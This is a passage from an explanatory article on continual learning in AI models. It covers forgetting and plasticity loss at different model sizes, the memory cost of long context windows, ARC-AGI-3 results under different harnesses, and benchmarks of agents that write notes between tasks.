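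Without old data, smaller models tended to forget more, and in the worst cases they lost up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining. But size wasn't the only difference between the models, because Bethune and colleagues trained each one on 100 tokens per weight, so the larger ones had also seen more text. They also used results from their smaller models to predict the final loss of the larger ones, and got within 0.83%. When forgetting raises the loss by only 0.05, though, an error of under 1% in the whole loss can still be a large part of that rise.

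Marek and colleagues also found that old data had a bigger effect than model size, and that a model can generate such data on its own. They prompted a 1-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 with only the marker that opens a document, and it wrote passages resembling its pretraining data, including the start of an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. They then trained it to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, while penalising any change in its predictions on these passages. The model learned Verilog, and its scores on tests of science and general knowledge barely fell.

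A developer who can't keep the original data may therefore still have a usable substitute. Knoblauch and colleagues proved that a perfect continual learner needs a perfect memory, which is hard to provide in practice, but the model can serve as an approximate record of its own past. It's less clear that this would protect what a system learned on the job last month. Random passages from a model will rarely mention one employer's taste in video editing, so developers would probably need to store examples of it or generate them deliberately.

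### Keeping hold of rare material

Larger models may have a particular advantage with material that comes up rarely. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied simple networks that learned a mixture of tasks and could represent only a limited number of features. They proved that if each feature is scored by multiplying how often its task appears by how much the feature helps with that task, the best network represents the highest-scoring features, up to its limit.

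For example, suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%. In both tasks, the features have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Weighted by each task's share of the data, the common task's first four features have importance 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, while the rare task's best feature has 0.05. A network with room for four features will learn nothing about the rare task, even with unlimited data, but a network with room for five will also learn the rare task's most useful feature.

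Huang and colleagues also repeatedly withheld a rare task for 1,280 training steps, then briefly brought it back. Small networks learned something about it each time but forgot it during the next gap. Larger networks had already learned the common tasks well, so further practice on them hardly changed the networks' weights. They kept what they had learned about the rare task and added to it. The team then pretrained language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights on ordinary text with some invented tasks mixed in. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks.

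This is encouraging for anyone who wants a model to learn from occasional feedback. If Patel corrected the same kind of mistake in a video only once a month, a larger model would be more likely to remember the first correction until the second arrived. But the experiments tested learning during pretraining, where the rare task keeps returning in a steady mixture, whereas an employer may mention something only once.

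### An experiment on the ability to keep learning

Even a model that forgot nothing could gradually get worse at learning. In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues drew wide attention to this loss of plasticity with a paper in *Nature*. They found that the loss tends to appear after long training on changing data, and sooner in smaller networks. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, measures how active each unit is and periodically gives the least active ones new starting weights. Most such experiments used small networks and artificial tasks, often based on recognising images.

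*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, published in June 2026, tested ordinary language models on natural text. Fernando Hernandez-Garcia, Tomas Figliolia and Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra trained eight models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. The models trained on eight languages in rotation: English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian. Each turn used 5 billion tokens of one language, and training lasted for up to 48 cycles through all eight languages.

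After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, then discarded the copy. They measured learning speed by the area under the copy's error curve during this training, where a smaller area meant faster learning. The main model never trained on Vietnamese, so the language was equally new to it at every test.

After the first cycle, the two smallest models immediately got worse at learning Vietnamese. Larger ones improved for a while because the other languages helped them. The model with 53 million weights improved by 0.5%, and the one with 314 million by more than 1.5%. Eventually, all eight began to get worse.

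These effects are small, a few per cent or less for the larger models. The researchers also define the onset of plasticity loss as the point where a model stops improving and starts to get worse, even though it may still be learning faster then than it did after the first cycle. For example, the model with 27 million weights reached this point after about 80 billion tokens, but took 320 billion to return to its first-cycle level.

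Some researchers attribute plasticity loss to sudden switches between tasks, which real training mostly avoids. To test this, the Zyphra researchers trained their three smallest models on a constant mixture of all eight languages. These models also lost plasticity, although the one with 27 million weights took 475 billion tokens to fall back to its initial level. Sudden switches therefore can't be the whole cause, at least in very small models.

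The researchers found no single cause for the loss of plasticity. Some networks had layers in which most units were barely active, including one where more than 95% were. Continual backpropagation would repair that kind of damage. But in the model with 12 million weights, which lost the most plasticity, the share of inactive units did not rise after the fifth cycle even though learning kept getting worse. Continual backpropagation might still help language models, but this result suggests that resetting inactive units would not fully solve the problem.

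### Predicting the onset in larger models

Onset came after 6 turns of training for the model with 5 million weights, 54 turns for the one with 53 million, and 118 turns for the one with 314 million. The researchers fitted a power law to the results for all eight models:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

Here T is the number of turns before onset, each turn is 5 billion tokens, and P is the number of weights. For a model with 1 billion weights, P^0.8269 is about 27.7 million, so T is about 360 turns, or 1.8 trillion tokens. The table extends the calculation.

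| Weights | Turns before onset | Tokens before onset | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 360 | 1.8 trillion | 1,800 |
| 7 billion | 1,800 | 9 trillion | 1,290 |
| 70 billion | 12,100 | 60 trillion | 860 |

A model 10 times as large lasts only 6.7 times as long before the problem appears. Because larger size delays the problem with diminishing returns, the paper concludes that scale alone won't prevent it.

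The figure for 70 billion weights is very uncertain, because such a model is more than 200 times larger than any the researchers tested. The law also fits some of the tested models poorly. For the model with 53 million weights, it predicts onset after 32 turns, but the actual figure was 54. The exponent has a standard error of 0.10. Moving it by that much in either direction, while keeping the line through the middle of the data, gives estimates from 28 trillion to 129 trillion tokens. The data don't rule out an exponent of 1, in which case the number of tokens per weight would stay constant as models grew.

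Even so, the law suggests where plasticity loss might matter. On Amodei's estimates, six months of a worker's experience is 13 million to 91 million tokens. That is less than 2% of one turn in the Zyphra experiment, so training on one worker's experience would barely move a model towards its onset. A system that kept learning from millions of users could reach its onset much sooner. According to the law, a small model already trained on 60,000 tokens per weight would be far past its onset before it was deployed.

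### Evidence from longer pretraining

According to the Zyphra paper, a 2025 paper on overtrained models by Jacob Springer and colleagues provides some independent support for the law. They found that models with 1 billion weights did worse after fine-tuning if pretraining had gone beyond 2 trillion tokens, which is close to the law's predicted onset of 1.8 trillion. They saw no consistent problem after 2 trillion tokens in models with 7 billion weights, for which the law predicts onset at 9 trillion.

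The agreement at 1 billion weights is encouraging, but it's a single point from a different kind of experiment. Springer and colleagues pretrained on a steady mixture and measured performance after fine-tuning, whereas the Zyphra researchers rotated languages and measured how quickly a model learned. The result at 7 billion weights is weaker evidence, because any law that puts onset later than 2 trillion tokens would fit it.

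Few studies have tested larger models for long enough to find their onset. In 2026, Cho and colleagues used models with more than a billion weights but trained them on only eight tasks. As of early October 2026, no later study seems to have measured onset in models larger than Zyphra's.

*FIRE* (2026) continued training a language model on new text and found that plasticity loss was worse the longer the model had been pretrained. But replacing all its weights with random ones did not help it learn better, because what it had already learned helped more than the lost plasticity hurt. The paper's own method, which changes the weights less drastically, did better than a full reset.

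A model's ability to learn depends on training settings as well as its size. One such setting is weight decay, which continually pulls weights towards zero. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found that stronger weight decay in pretraining led to larger gains from later fine-tuning, even when the model looked worse at the end of pretraining. Developers who choose settings only by how well the pretrained model predicts text may therefore produce one that is harder to improve. The Zyphra researchers used a common value, 0.1, throughout their experiment, so their law might differ with stronger weight decay.

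### Lampinen's case for scale

Lampinen, a co-author of Huang and colleagues' paper, is more optimistic than the Zyphra researchers. He argues that scale and pretraining have "substantially reduced" both forgetting and plasticity loss. Developers pretrain a language model on one mixture of text, continue on another, fine-tune it on examples and then apply RL. This process wouldn't work if the later stages badly damaged what the model had learned earlier, or if the model could no longer learn. He also cites evidence that old knowledge often survives inside a network that seems to have lost it, and that retraining only the final layers can recover it.

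I find the argument from current practice persuasive but limited. It shows that a large model can survive several big changes in its training when people supervise the process and can adjust the data or discard a failed run. A system that learned on the job would have to survive many more changes, perhaps without anybody checking each one. Developers also use weight decay and other precautions, as Lampinen says, so their success can't be due to size alone.

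The two views are mostly compatible. Lampinen grants that scale and pretraining have not eliminated either problem, and the Zyphra researchers accept that larger models can train for much longer before they show signs of plasticity loss. But the Zyphra researchers also call that loss a "fundamental and extremely general property" of training neural networks, which is a much broader claim than an experiment on models of up to 314 million weights can support. Even if every model eventually loses plasticity, a developer who replaces its model each year needs each one to keep learning for only a year.

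Lampinen thinks language models are weakest at a different part of continual learning, which is using what they have learned to learn the next thing faster. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts usually picks up a new one more easily, and learning it may improve their understanding of the old ones. In the Zyphra experiment, training on other languages gave larger models a bigger head start in Vietnamese. The gain was about three times as large for the model with 314 million weights as for the one with 53 million, but it was small for both. Harmon and colleagues tested whether new training improves old abilities. They found large gains in mathematics and logic, but their paper contradicts itself on whether these gains grow or shrink with model size.

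## Measurements of learning inside the context window

Broad training can't include one employer's habits, so Amodei's case depends on how well a model learns from what it reads during a session. Researchers can measure this directly by varying the number of examples, testing accuracy as the context window fills, or giving a model an unfamiliar game and counting its moves. Results for short sessions improved very quickly in 2026, but researchers have much less evidence about sessions as long as a job.

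### How attention uses earlier tokens

In each layer, a transformer computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. The query determines which earlier tokens are relevant, the key determines which queries will match this token, and the value is the information it passes on. For token t, the model compares the query qₜ with the key kᵢ of every token so far, then takes a weighted average of the values vᵢ:

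output = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(qₜ·kᵢ/√d) ÷ Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ/√d)

Here d is the number of entries in each key. The aᵢ are shares that add up to 1, and the tokens whose keys best match the query get the largest shares. This lets a model's next suggestion draw on the paragraph that Patel rewrote.

A model keeps intermediate results, called keys and values, for earlier tokens in its KV (key-value) cache. These don't change when new text arrives.

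### What six months of context would cost

Suppose a model has 80 layers with 8 key-value heads each (a head is a separate set of keys and values). Each key or value has 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes. One token then needs

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

The first 2 accounts for storing both a key and a value. The result is the 320 kilobytes per token that Patel quoted for Llama 3, with 1,024 bytes to the kilobyte. A million tokens take about 328 GB.

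A job that involves 12,000 tokens an hour of reading, writing and conversation would produce 12 million tokens in 1,000 hours, or about six months. The cache for a single user would take about 3.9 TB and need 21 chips with 192 GB of memory each, before counting the model's weights. Computation grows faster than storage because every token is compared with all the earlier ones. Going from one million tokens to 12 million multiplies the cache by 12 but the comparisons by about 144.

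These figures are illustrations, and newer designs need much less memory. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model uses about 70 kilobytes per token, because it stores one compressed list per layer and reconstructs the keys and values from it. At that rate, 12 million tokens need about 0.84 TB, which would fit on five of the same chips. Kimi Linear, a 2025 design from Moonshot AI, uses ordinary attention in only a quarter of its layers, which shrinks the cache by up to 75%.

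*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes Google's experimental Titans and Hope designs, which replace the growing cache with a fixed-size memory. But standard transformers did better than Hope at finding particular facts in a text. Infinite Faculty describes another approach, which compresses a finished cache into fewer keys and values. Researchers can sometimes combine compressed caches from different collections of text.

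These savings have not yet led to much longer windows in the leading products. IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) gives the mid-October 2026 rankings from Arena, a site where users compare models. The top ten general models all had windows of 1 or 1.05 million tokens. Several companies already offered one to two million in January. At the 30-fold annual growth Epoch AI estimated, windows would have become about 13 times longer in those nine months.

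A few models outside this list have longer windows. Meta advertised a window of 10 million tokens for Llama 4 Scout in April 2025, but had trained it on contexts of only 256,000. Amodei blamed this kind of mismatch for poor performance in long contexts.

### More examples and larger models

Larger models generally learn more from examples in their context, as OpenAI reported for GPT-3 in 2020. Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google ran a harder test in 2023, giving models examples with swapped labels, so that a favourable film review was marked "negative" and a hostile one "positive". Large models could follow the new rule, while small models mostly ignored the examples and used the labels' ordinary meanings. In the Bayesian account of in-context learning, the examples had to outweigh the expectations the models had formed in training, and they did so more easily in the larger models. An assistant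 needs the same ability to follow an employer's unusual preferences.

The number of examples also matters. In 2024, Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 1.5 Pro hundreds or thousands of examples, compared with a handful in earlier tests. Accuracy kept rising on many tasks and sometimes matched fine-tuning. On a set of competition mathematics problems, though, accuracy fell beyond a certain number of examples, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why. A longer record therefore usually helps, but a company can't assume that each additional month of records will improve accuracy.

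### Accuracy as the window fills

The attention formula helps explain why long contexts are difficult. Suppose one relevant token has a score (the number inside the exponential) of 10, and all n other tokens have a score of 0. The relevant token's share of attention is e¹⁰ ÷ (e¹⁰ + n), which is 96% among 1,000 other tokens, 18% among 100,000 and 2% among a million. A score of about 17 would restore the 96% share among a million tokens, but training only on short contexts doesn't require a model to learn such strong matches. Real models combine many heads and layers, so these percentages don't predict accuracy, but they make Amodei's explanation plausible.

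In 2025, Ali Modarressi and colleagues published NoLiMa, a test of whether models can find a fact in a long text when the question uses different words. For example, a model reads that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House and has to answer which character has been to Dresden. GPT-4o scored 99.3% with short texts and 69.7% with 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its window. Most of the other models lost more than half of their short-text score.

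Newer models are much better at finding information in a long context. In one test, a model is given a million-token conversation that includes eight nearly identical requests and must reproduce the answer to a particular one. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% on this test, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about four months earlier, scored 18.5%. Opus is Anthropic's more powerful line, so the gain may not come entirely from better handling of long contexts.

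Finding a passage is easier than learning a skill from it. In one of the Hope experiments, a model had to use material in its context to learn to translate two rare languages, first Manchu and then Kalamang. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, ordinary in-context learning of the second language caused catastrophic forgetting of the first. A model with fixed weights can therefore still forget what it learned earlier in a session. Adding memory that updates some weights recovered most of the lost performance. The models had at most 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and a leading model might manage both languages.

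In his interview with Patel, Amodei called long context an engineering problem and said that inference, the work of running a trained model, was "the only thing blocking" it. The evidence mostly supports him up to a million tokens, where storage is affordable and retrieval has improved quickly without any published change in the basic approach. Even at that length, a retrieval score of 76% is too low for an assistant that must follow every instruction.

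His claim is still a forecast beyond a million tokens. In the longest relevant result, a version of Hope fine-tuned for the test answered over 90% of questions about facts scattered through 10 million tokens. Those facts are much simpler than six months of an editor's corrections. Leading companies may have kept their windows at a million tokens because of cost or low demand, so the pause doesn't prove there is a scientific obstacle. But designs with fixed-size memory are still at the research stage, and if six months of work requires one of them, engineering alone won't be enough.

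### Learning a game without instructions

Most long-context tests give the model all the information it needs. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, requires the model to find information by acting. The benchmark consists of 135 small games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no rules and no stated goal. Each game has at least six levels. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, the first level is a tutorial, and later ones require players to combine what they have learned. The designers aimed for games that a person could finish in about 20 minutes.

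The score depends on how quickly a system learns as well as on how far it gets. According to *Schema* (2026), a system earns (h/a)² for each completed level, up to a maximum of 1.15, where h is the human baseline number of actions and a is the number the system used. Each level is weighted by its number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1. The score for the game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

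For example, the weights of a six-level game add up to 21. A system that completes the first three levels in the same number of actions as the human baseline scores (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or 28.6%. If it needs twice as many actions, it scores a quarter of that, 7.1%.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored about 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded attempts by two models that scored below 0.5%, and found that they sometimes won a level without understanding it. ARC Prize uses "continual learning" to mean carrying knowledge from one level to the next. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 finished level 1 in 37 actions while acting on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. It carried that theory into level 2, which required pushing objects and matching shapes, and never recovered.

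Scores rose quickly after that. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2%, which ARC Prize attributed to better logical reasoning, according to The Decoder. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. All of these scores come from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same simple interface. By December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on this harness with 81.2%, according to a news report by Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

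Smaller or cheaper models have lagged behind larger ones on ARC-AGI-3, which tests learning by exploration. ARC Prize's *Results* lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 78.1% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% and 2.8%. Learning by exploration seems to need a stronger model than solving puzzles from examples does. These models differ in training as well as size, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

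### The same weights in different software

GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% with the same weights when ARC Prize ran it in the Provider Adapter harness, which lets a model use the context-management features its developer designed. In the Standard harness, the model has to choose what to write in the notes it carries forward to later moves. The adapter also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long histories (compaction). The best run with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best run in the Standard harness.

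OpenAI had found the same effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote a sixth as many tokens. ARC Prize responded that it leaves out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder.

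The table compares the two OpenAI models. ARC Prize keeps the semi-private games unpublished and runs the tests on them itself.

| Model | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% (semi-private), 13.3% (public) | 38.3% (public) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% (semi-private) | 99.9% (semi-private) |

Both the model and the harness made a large difference to the score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people, including TNW's own reporters, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which credits the new model with the effect of the harness. But even in the Standard harness, replacing Sol with Astra raised the score by 55 points.

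Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none". It presumably had little hidden reasoning to preserve in that run, so much of the benefit probably came from a fuller record of the game.

An employer would buy a model together with its software, so the 99.9% score better measures what the whole system can learn during a game. The Standard score is more useful for comparing models. It also tests whether a model can decide for itself what is worth writing down. A system that keeps notes for months would have to do this well.

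Compaction evidently did little harm here, whereas Patel found that summaries in Claude Code lost the reasons for earlier decisions. The difference may be that a short game with fixed rules is much easier to summarise than a long collaboration.

An older model can learn even more with better software. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which a model writes the rules of each game as a program, checks the program against past moves and uses it to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, up from 13.3%. ARC Prize has not verified the result. The researchers reran any game that scored below 80 and kept the better score, and they could study the public games while designing the harness. These advantages are unlikely to explain the whole rise.

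The AI company Tufa Labs also had a small open model treat each game as a programming problem, and won a mid-year prize with it, according to ARC Prize (2026). Faisal reports that Tufa Labs later won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%.

ARC-AGI-3 is now good evidence against the view that models always need more experience than people do. According to ARC Prize, Astra used on average 51.7% fewer actions per level in the adapter than the human baseline. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar games Astra practised in training. If it practised many, the result would still support Amodei's view that varied training produces models that learn well within a session.

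The result is harder to apply to jobs. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and don't represent the complexity of the real world. Pressing a key in a game has an immediate, repeatable effect, while an editor who cuts a scene may wait days for the audience's reaction, which could have had many other causes. Like the earlier ARC puzzles, the benchmark doesn't measure what a system carries over from one game to the next.

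### Working for longer

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of mostly programming tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025, METR reported that this time horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019 and was roughly an hour for the best model. Its 2026 figures for leading models are many hours, close to the longest that its tasks can measure reliably.

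Longer horizons show that models can keep to a plan, notice mistakes and recover from them over more steps. This answers part of Greenblatt's 2025 objection that models failed at useful tasks because they were poor agents. Working over longer horizons also requires some learning within the task, since a programmer or a model has to find out how unfamiliar code works before changing it.

But a time horizon doesn't measure how much a system learns. It is based on how long a person would take to do a task, and a model may finish much sooner. Every task starts afresh, so a model that improved with practice would get the same score as one that didn't, if they were equally good at the start.

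The people METR timed were also mostly new to the work. When METR compared them with programmers who maintained the code, the newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long. By that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer eight hours might take an experienced colleague about 30 to 90 minutes. The colleague is faster because of what they learned over months on the job, which a model with an eight-hour horizon hasn't necessarily learned.

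### The same facts in the context and in the weights

A developer could try to preserve what a model learned in a session by fine-tuning it on a record of that session. In 2025, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Stanford tested whether a model can use facts as well after fine-tuning as it can when they are in its context. They invented facts that no model could have seen before, and either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on them or put them in its context. Then they asked it questions that required a simple inference.

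One set of questions tested whether a model could reverse a relationship it had learned. A model that has learned that an invented person composed a piece should be able to name the composer when asked about the piece. The fine-tuned model almost always failed when the training text had given the fact in only one direction. When the facts were in its context, the model answered nearly all such questions correctly. Putting facts in context also worked better than fine-tuning for several kinds of logical inference. There were exceptions, and a fine-tuned model could answer reversed questions when the facts belonged to a larger connected body of knowledge.

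The difference may come from how each method works. Gradient steps make the training sentence more likely as written, but the objective doesn't require the reversed sentence to become more likely too. When the sentence is in the context window, attention can retrieve it from either name.

For Patel's editor, this means fine-tuning on the remark "cut the sponsor's joke" might teach the model to repeat the remark without teaching it to recognise the next joke that should be cut. The experiment used an older model and short invented facts, so newer models may do better. But it compared both methods directly on the same information, and the result is a reason to keep important records available as text even after training on them.

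Lampinen and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They had the model generate inferences from the facts while the facts were in its context, then added those inferences to the fine-tuning data. This improved the fine-tuned model's answers, sometimes beyond what context alone achieved. But the method takes more computation, and the inferences have to be generated without knowing which ones will be needed later.

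In a second 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues tested retrieval instead. They found that bringing relevant past experiences back into the context helped models use information that had not mattered when they first learned it. Both remedies still need a person or program to decide what is relevant. Lampinen has since written on Infinite Faculty that models often learn a new task well in context, but that "there is not a universal recipe" for carrying that knowledge beyond that context.

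## Tests of agents that keep notes between tasks

An agent is a model that can take actions, such as running programs or sending messages, through a harness. If its weights stay fixed, it can carry what it learns from one task to the next only in external memory, such as a file of notes. In several tests of such agents, published in 2026, most capable models improved with experience. But the notes agents write are often less useful than the raw records they are based on, and some notes make later work worse.

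### From a mistake to a lesson

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested an agent that serves a bank's customers. The agent talks to a simulated customer and makes changes in the bank's database. Afterwards it learns whether the final state of the database was right. It then writes a rule of the form "when this happens, do that" and the question a future agent would ask when it needed the rule. The memory system stores both. In a later conversation, the agent searches the stored rules and can act on any it finds.

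Each step in keeping and using notes can fail. Feedback may be late, wrong or missing. The agent may blame the wrong action for a failure, or write a rule that is too narrow to reuse or too broad to be safe. For example, if Patel tells an AI video editor that a joke drags and the editor writes down "cut jokes", it may cut the best lines from the next episode. A later edit to the notes may delete a condition that mattered. When the agent searches its notes, it may miss the rule, or it may read the rule and not follow it.

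Tablan and colleagues guarded against some of these failures. Their agent could save notes only after a conversation ended, so a confident mistake partway through did not go into its notes. If the agent failed and nobody told it the right answer, it could record only what to avoid.

The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that the trade-off between stability and plasticity also arises in external memory. An agent that freely rewrites its notes can pick up new lessons quickly but may lose old ones, while an agent that never rewrites them keeps rules that no longer apply.

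### Measuring what an agent has learned

A high score doesn't show that an agent has learned anything, because the model may have had the ability from the start. A rise from the first task to the last isn't enough either, since the later tasks may be easier. Researchers can correct for both by running the same agent a second time and wiping its memory before each task:

learning gain = (last score − first score, with memory) − (last score − first score, without memory)

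Suppose one agent's score rises from 30 to 50 and another's from 70 to 75, and neither would have improved without memory. The first has learned more (20 points against 5), though it scores lower. But if the first agent would have reached 42 without memory, only 8 of its 20 points come from learning.

The second agent also had less room to improve. It gained 5 of the 30 points it lacked, or 17%, while the first gained 20 of 70, or 29%. The first agent improved more both in points and as a share of the points it lacked, but these two measures can rank agents differently, and few published tests include all the numbers needed to compare them.

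### Games with unfamiliar rules

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 20 text games whose hidden rules often contradict common sense, so a model can't do well just by recalling what it learned in training. In one game, a player earns a promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch, while hard work achieves nothing. In each of three separate trials, each agent played a game five times, or ten if the game was hard. The researchers measured improvement by comparing the average score in the last two or three plays with the average in the first two or three, on a scale where 100 is roughly the best possible score.

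Eleven models ran in OpenCode, an open-source harness. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 61.0, and improved by 23.0 points. GPT-6 Astra averaged 56.1 and improved by 23.8. Qwen 3.8 Max improved the most, by 25.2 points, and averaged 51.1. GPT-5 Mini had the lowest average, 22.3, and the smallest improvement, 9.2.

These figures are not adjusted for how the agents would have performed without memory. The researchers ran agents without memory for only three of the models, in a simpler setup where they also compared ways of storing experience. The table gives the learning gains after subtracting the results without memory.

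| What the agent keeps | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete records of earlier plays | 16.5 | 16.6 | 6.0 |
| Written reflections on each play | 16.7 | 14.5 | 3.7 |
| General reasoning lessons | 17.4 | 8.0 | −0.3 |
| Instructions and code revised after each play | 14.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Workflows taken from successful plays | 5.8 | 4.5 | −2.8 |

Opus 5 learned about as much from written lessons as from complete records, while Kimi K3 did much better with the records. Opus 5's figures may all be a few points too high, because its score without memory fell by 5.1 points during the test, perhaps by chance. This doesn't affect comparisons between Opus 5's own figures.

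A written lesson can mislead an agent. In a game about making gems, one Opus 5 agent tried to fuse two gems and failed. Its revised instructions then prohibited a whole class of combinations, including one that would have worked. A complete record would have shown only that one attempt had failed.

The harness also made a large difference. Opus 5 improved by 21.3 points in OpenCode and by 27.1 in Claude Code. GPT-5.6 Sol improved by 14.5 in OpenCode and by 22.2 in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. But these harnesses keep earlier plays in the same session, so the results partly measure learning inside the context window.

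In ten of the games, the characters or layout can change between plays while the rules stay the same. When these games repeated exactly, Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.90 points per play and Opus 5 by 4.10. When the details changed, Sonnet 5 improved by 2.23 and Opus 5 by 3.51. A test with only exact repeats would have made Sonnet 5 look like the better learner. Some weaker agents noted a successful dish's position on the menu instead of what the king liked about it, so the note was useless once the menu changed.

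Li and colleagues also had 21 to 30 college students play each game, and report that the best humans reached higher peak scores than any agent. This comparison favours the humans, because it sets the best of more than 20 players in each game against an agent's average over three trials. Even so, the difference was small, 84.3 against 81.8 for Opus 5 in Claude Code. The average student peaked at 43.6 and improved by 10.4 points, and ten of the eleven models in OpenCode did better on both measures. Some students may not have tried very hard. But as with ARC-AGI-3, it's difficult to argue from these games that models need more experience than an ordinary person to learn a small set of rules.

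### Assignments that build on one another

The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) resembles a job more closely. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks for 89 occupations, and each task has five assignments, called levels. In one task, a company uses an old processor design. The agent first lists which recent fixes affect the company's chips. It then uses that list to explain a faulty counter, adapt a fix to the old design, get approval from a security architect and warn customers about defects. An agent must pass each level to reach the next, and it passes only if its work meets every item on a checklist, which averages 27 items.

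The researchers tested 17 combinations of 11 models and four harnesses. In one run, the agent could submit its work once per level and got no detailed feedback. In another, an agent that failed learned which checklist category it had failed and could try once more. With this feedback and the extra attempt, the share of levels passed rose by a median of 5.3 percentage points across the combinations. The best system, Opus 5 in Claude Code, went from 42.2% to 47.7%, and completed all five levels in 23.3% of tasks.

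The 5.3 points do not measure learning, because an agent could use the feedback to repair its work without retaining anything for later tasks, and repairing one level also lets it attempt the next. According to the paper, measuring what agents retain across tasks would take a separate comparison, with memory reset before each task.

The low completion rates don't show that agents fail to learn either. Levels that an agent never reaches count as failures. Opus 5 passed about 76% of the levels it attempted in the run with feedback. An agent that learned nothing and had a 76% chance of passing each level would complete all five about 25% of the time, close to the actual 23.3%. Later levels have longer checklists, so some learning may be offsetting the extra difficulty, but the exam can't separate the two effects.

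The marking may also be too strict, because one wrongly failed item is enough to end a task. A language model marked the work, and its marks matched people's on 96.9% of individual checklist items. If the mismatches were random, its marks would match people's on all 27 items of an average level only 42% of the time. In practice the mismatches probably cluster, and many would not change the result.

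*Holding a Steady Course* (Fan, Steenhoek and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of learning across tasks. It uses SkillFlow, a benchmark of 166 tasks in 20 families, where the tasks in each family share a workflow and get harder. The paper compares agents without memory to agents that write skills, which are reusable instructions for a type of task. Some of the skill-writing agents used SkillFlow's standard method, and others used KEEL, the paper's own method. KEEL links every claim in a skill to test results, hides claims that later results contradict, and keeps separate lessons about failures.

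On the first task of each family, when there was nothing to remember, KEEL and the standard method did equally well. On the second to eighth tasks, KEEL averaged 6.2 points above the standard method and 11.9 above agents without memory. Comparing only the first and last scores could have missed this improvement, because the tasks get harder. KEEL also raised the cost per task, from $0.19 to $0.80 with Claude Opus 4.6.

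*The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, found a decline in scores on its benchmark, Trainee-Bench. Agents worked as trainees in a simulated office, where they had to ask colleagues or search files for missing information. After the first day, they learned which steps they had missed and wrote lessons for themselves. The second day had the same kinds of task with different details. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.42 to 0.36, and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.36 to 0.33.

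Scores on hard tasks rose slightly, by 0.04 and 0.03, and scores on easy ones fell by 0.11 and 0.12. Fu and colleagues suggest that agents made few mistakes on easy tasks and so had few lessons, and that these few may have misled them. Agents also often failed at a different step on the second day, where their lessons didn't help. This is weak evidence about current agents, because the two models date from 2024 and January 2025. The comparison also didn't include a second day without memory, so part of the decline could be chance.

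### Notes that another model can use

Tablan and colleagues gave their bank agent the same 97 tasks four times. In every version, the agent could search about 700 documents on bank policy. Without memory, Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts. When it wrote its own lessons knowing only whether it had succeeded, the success rate rose to 10.3%. When it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, the rate was 17.0%. The same corrections raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%.

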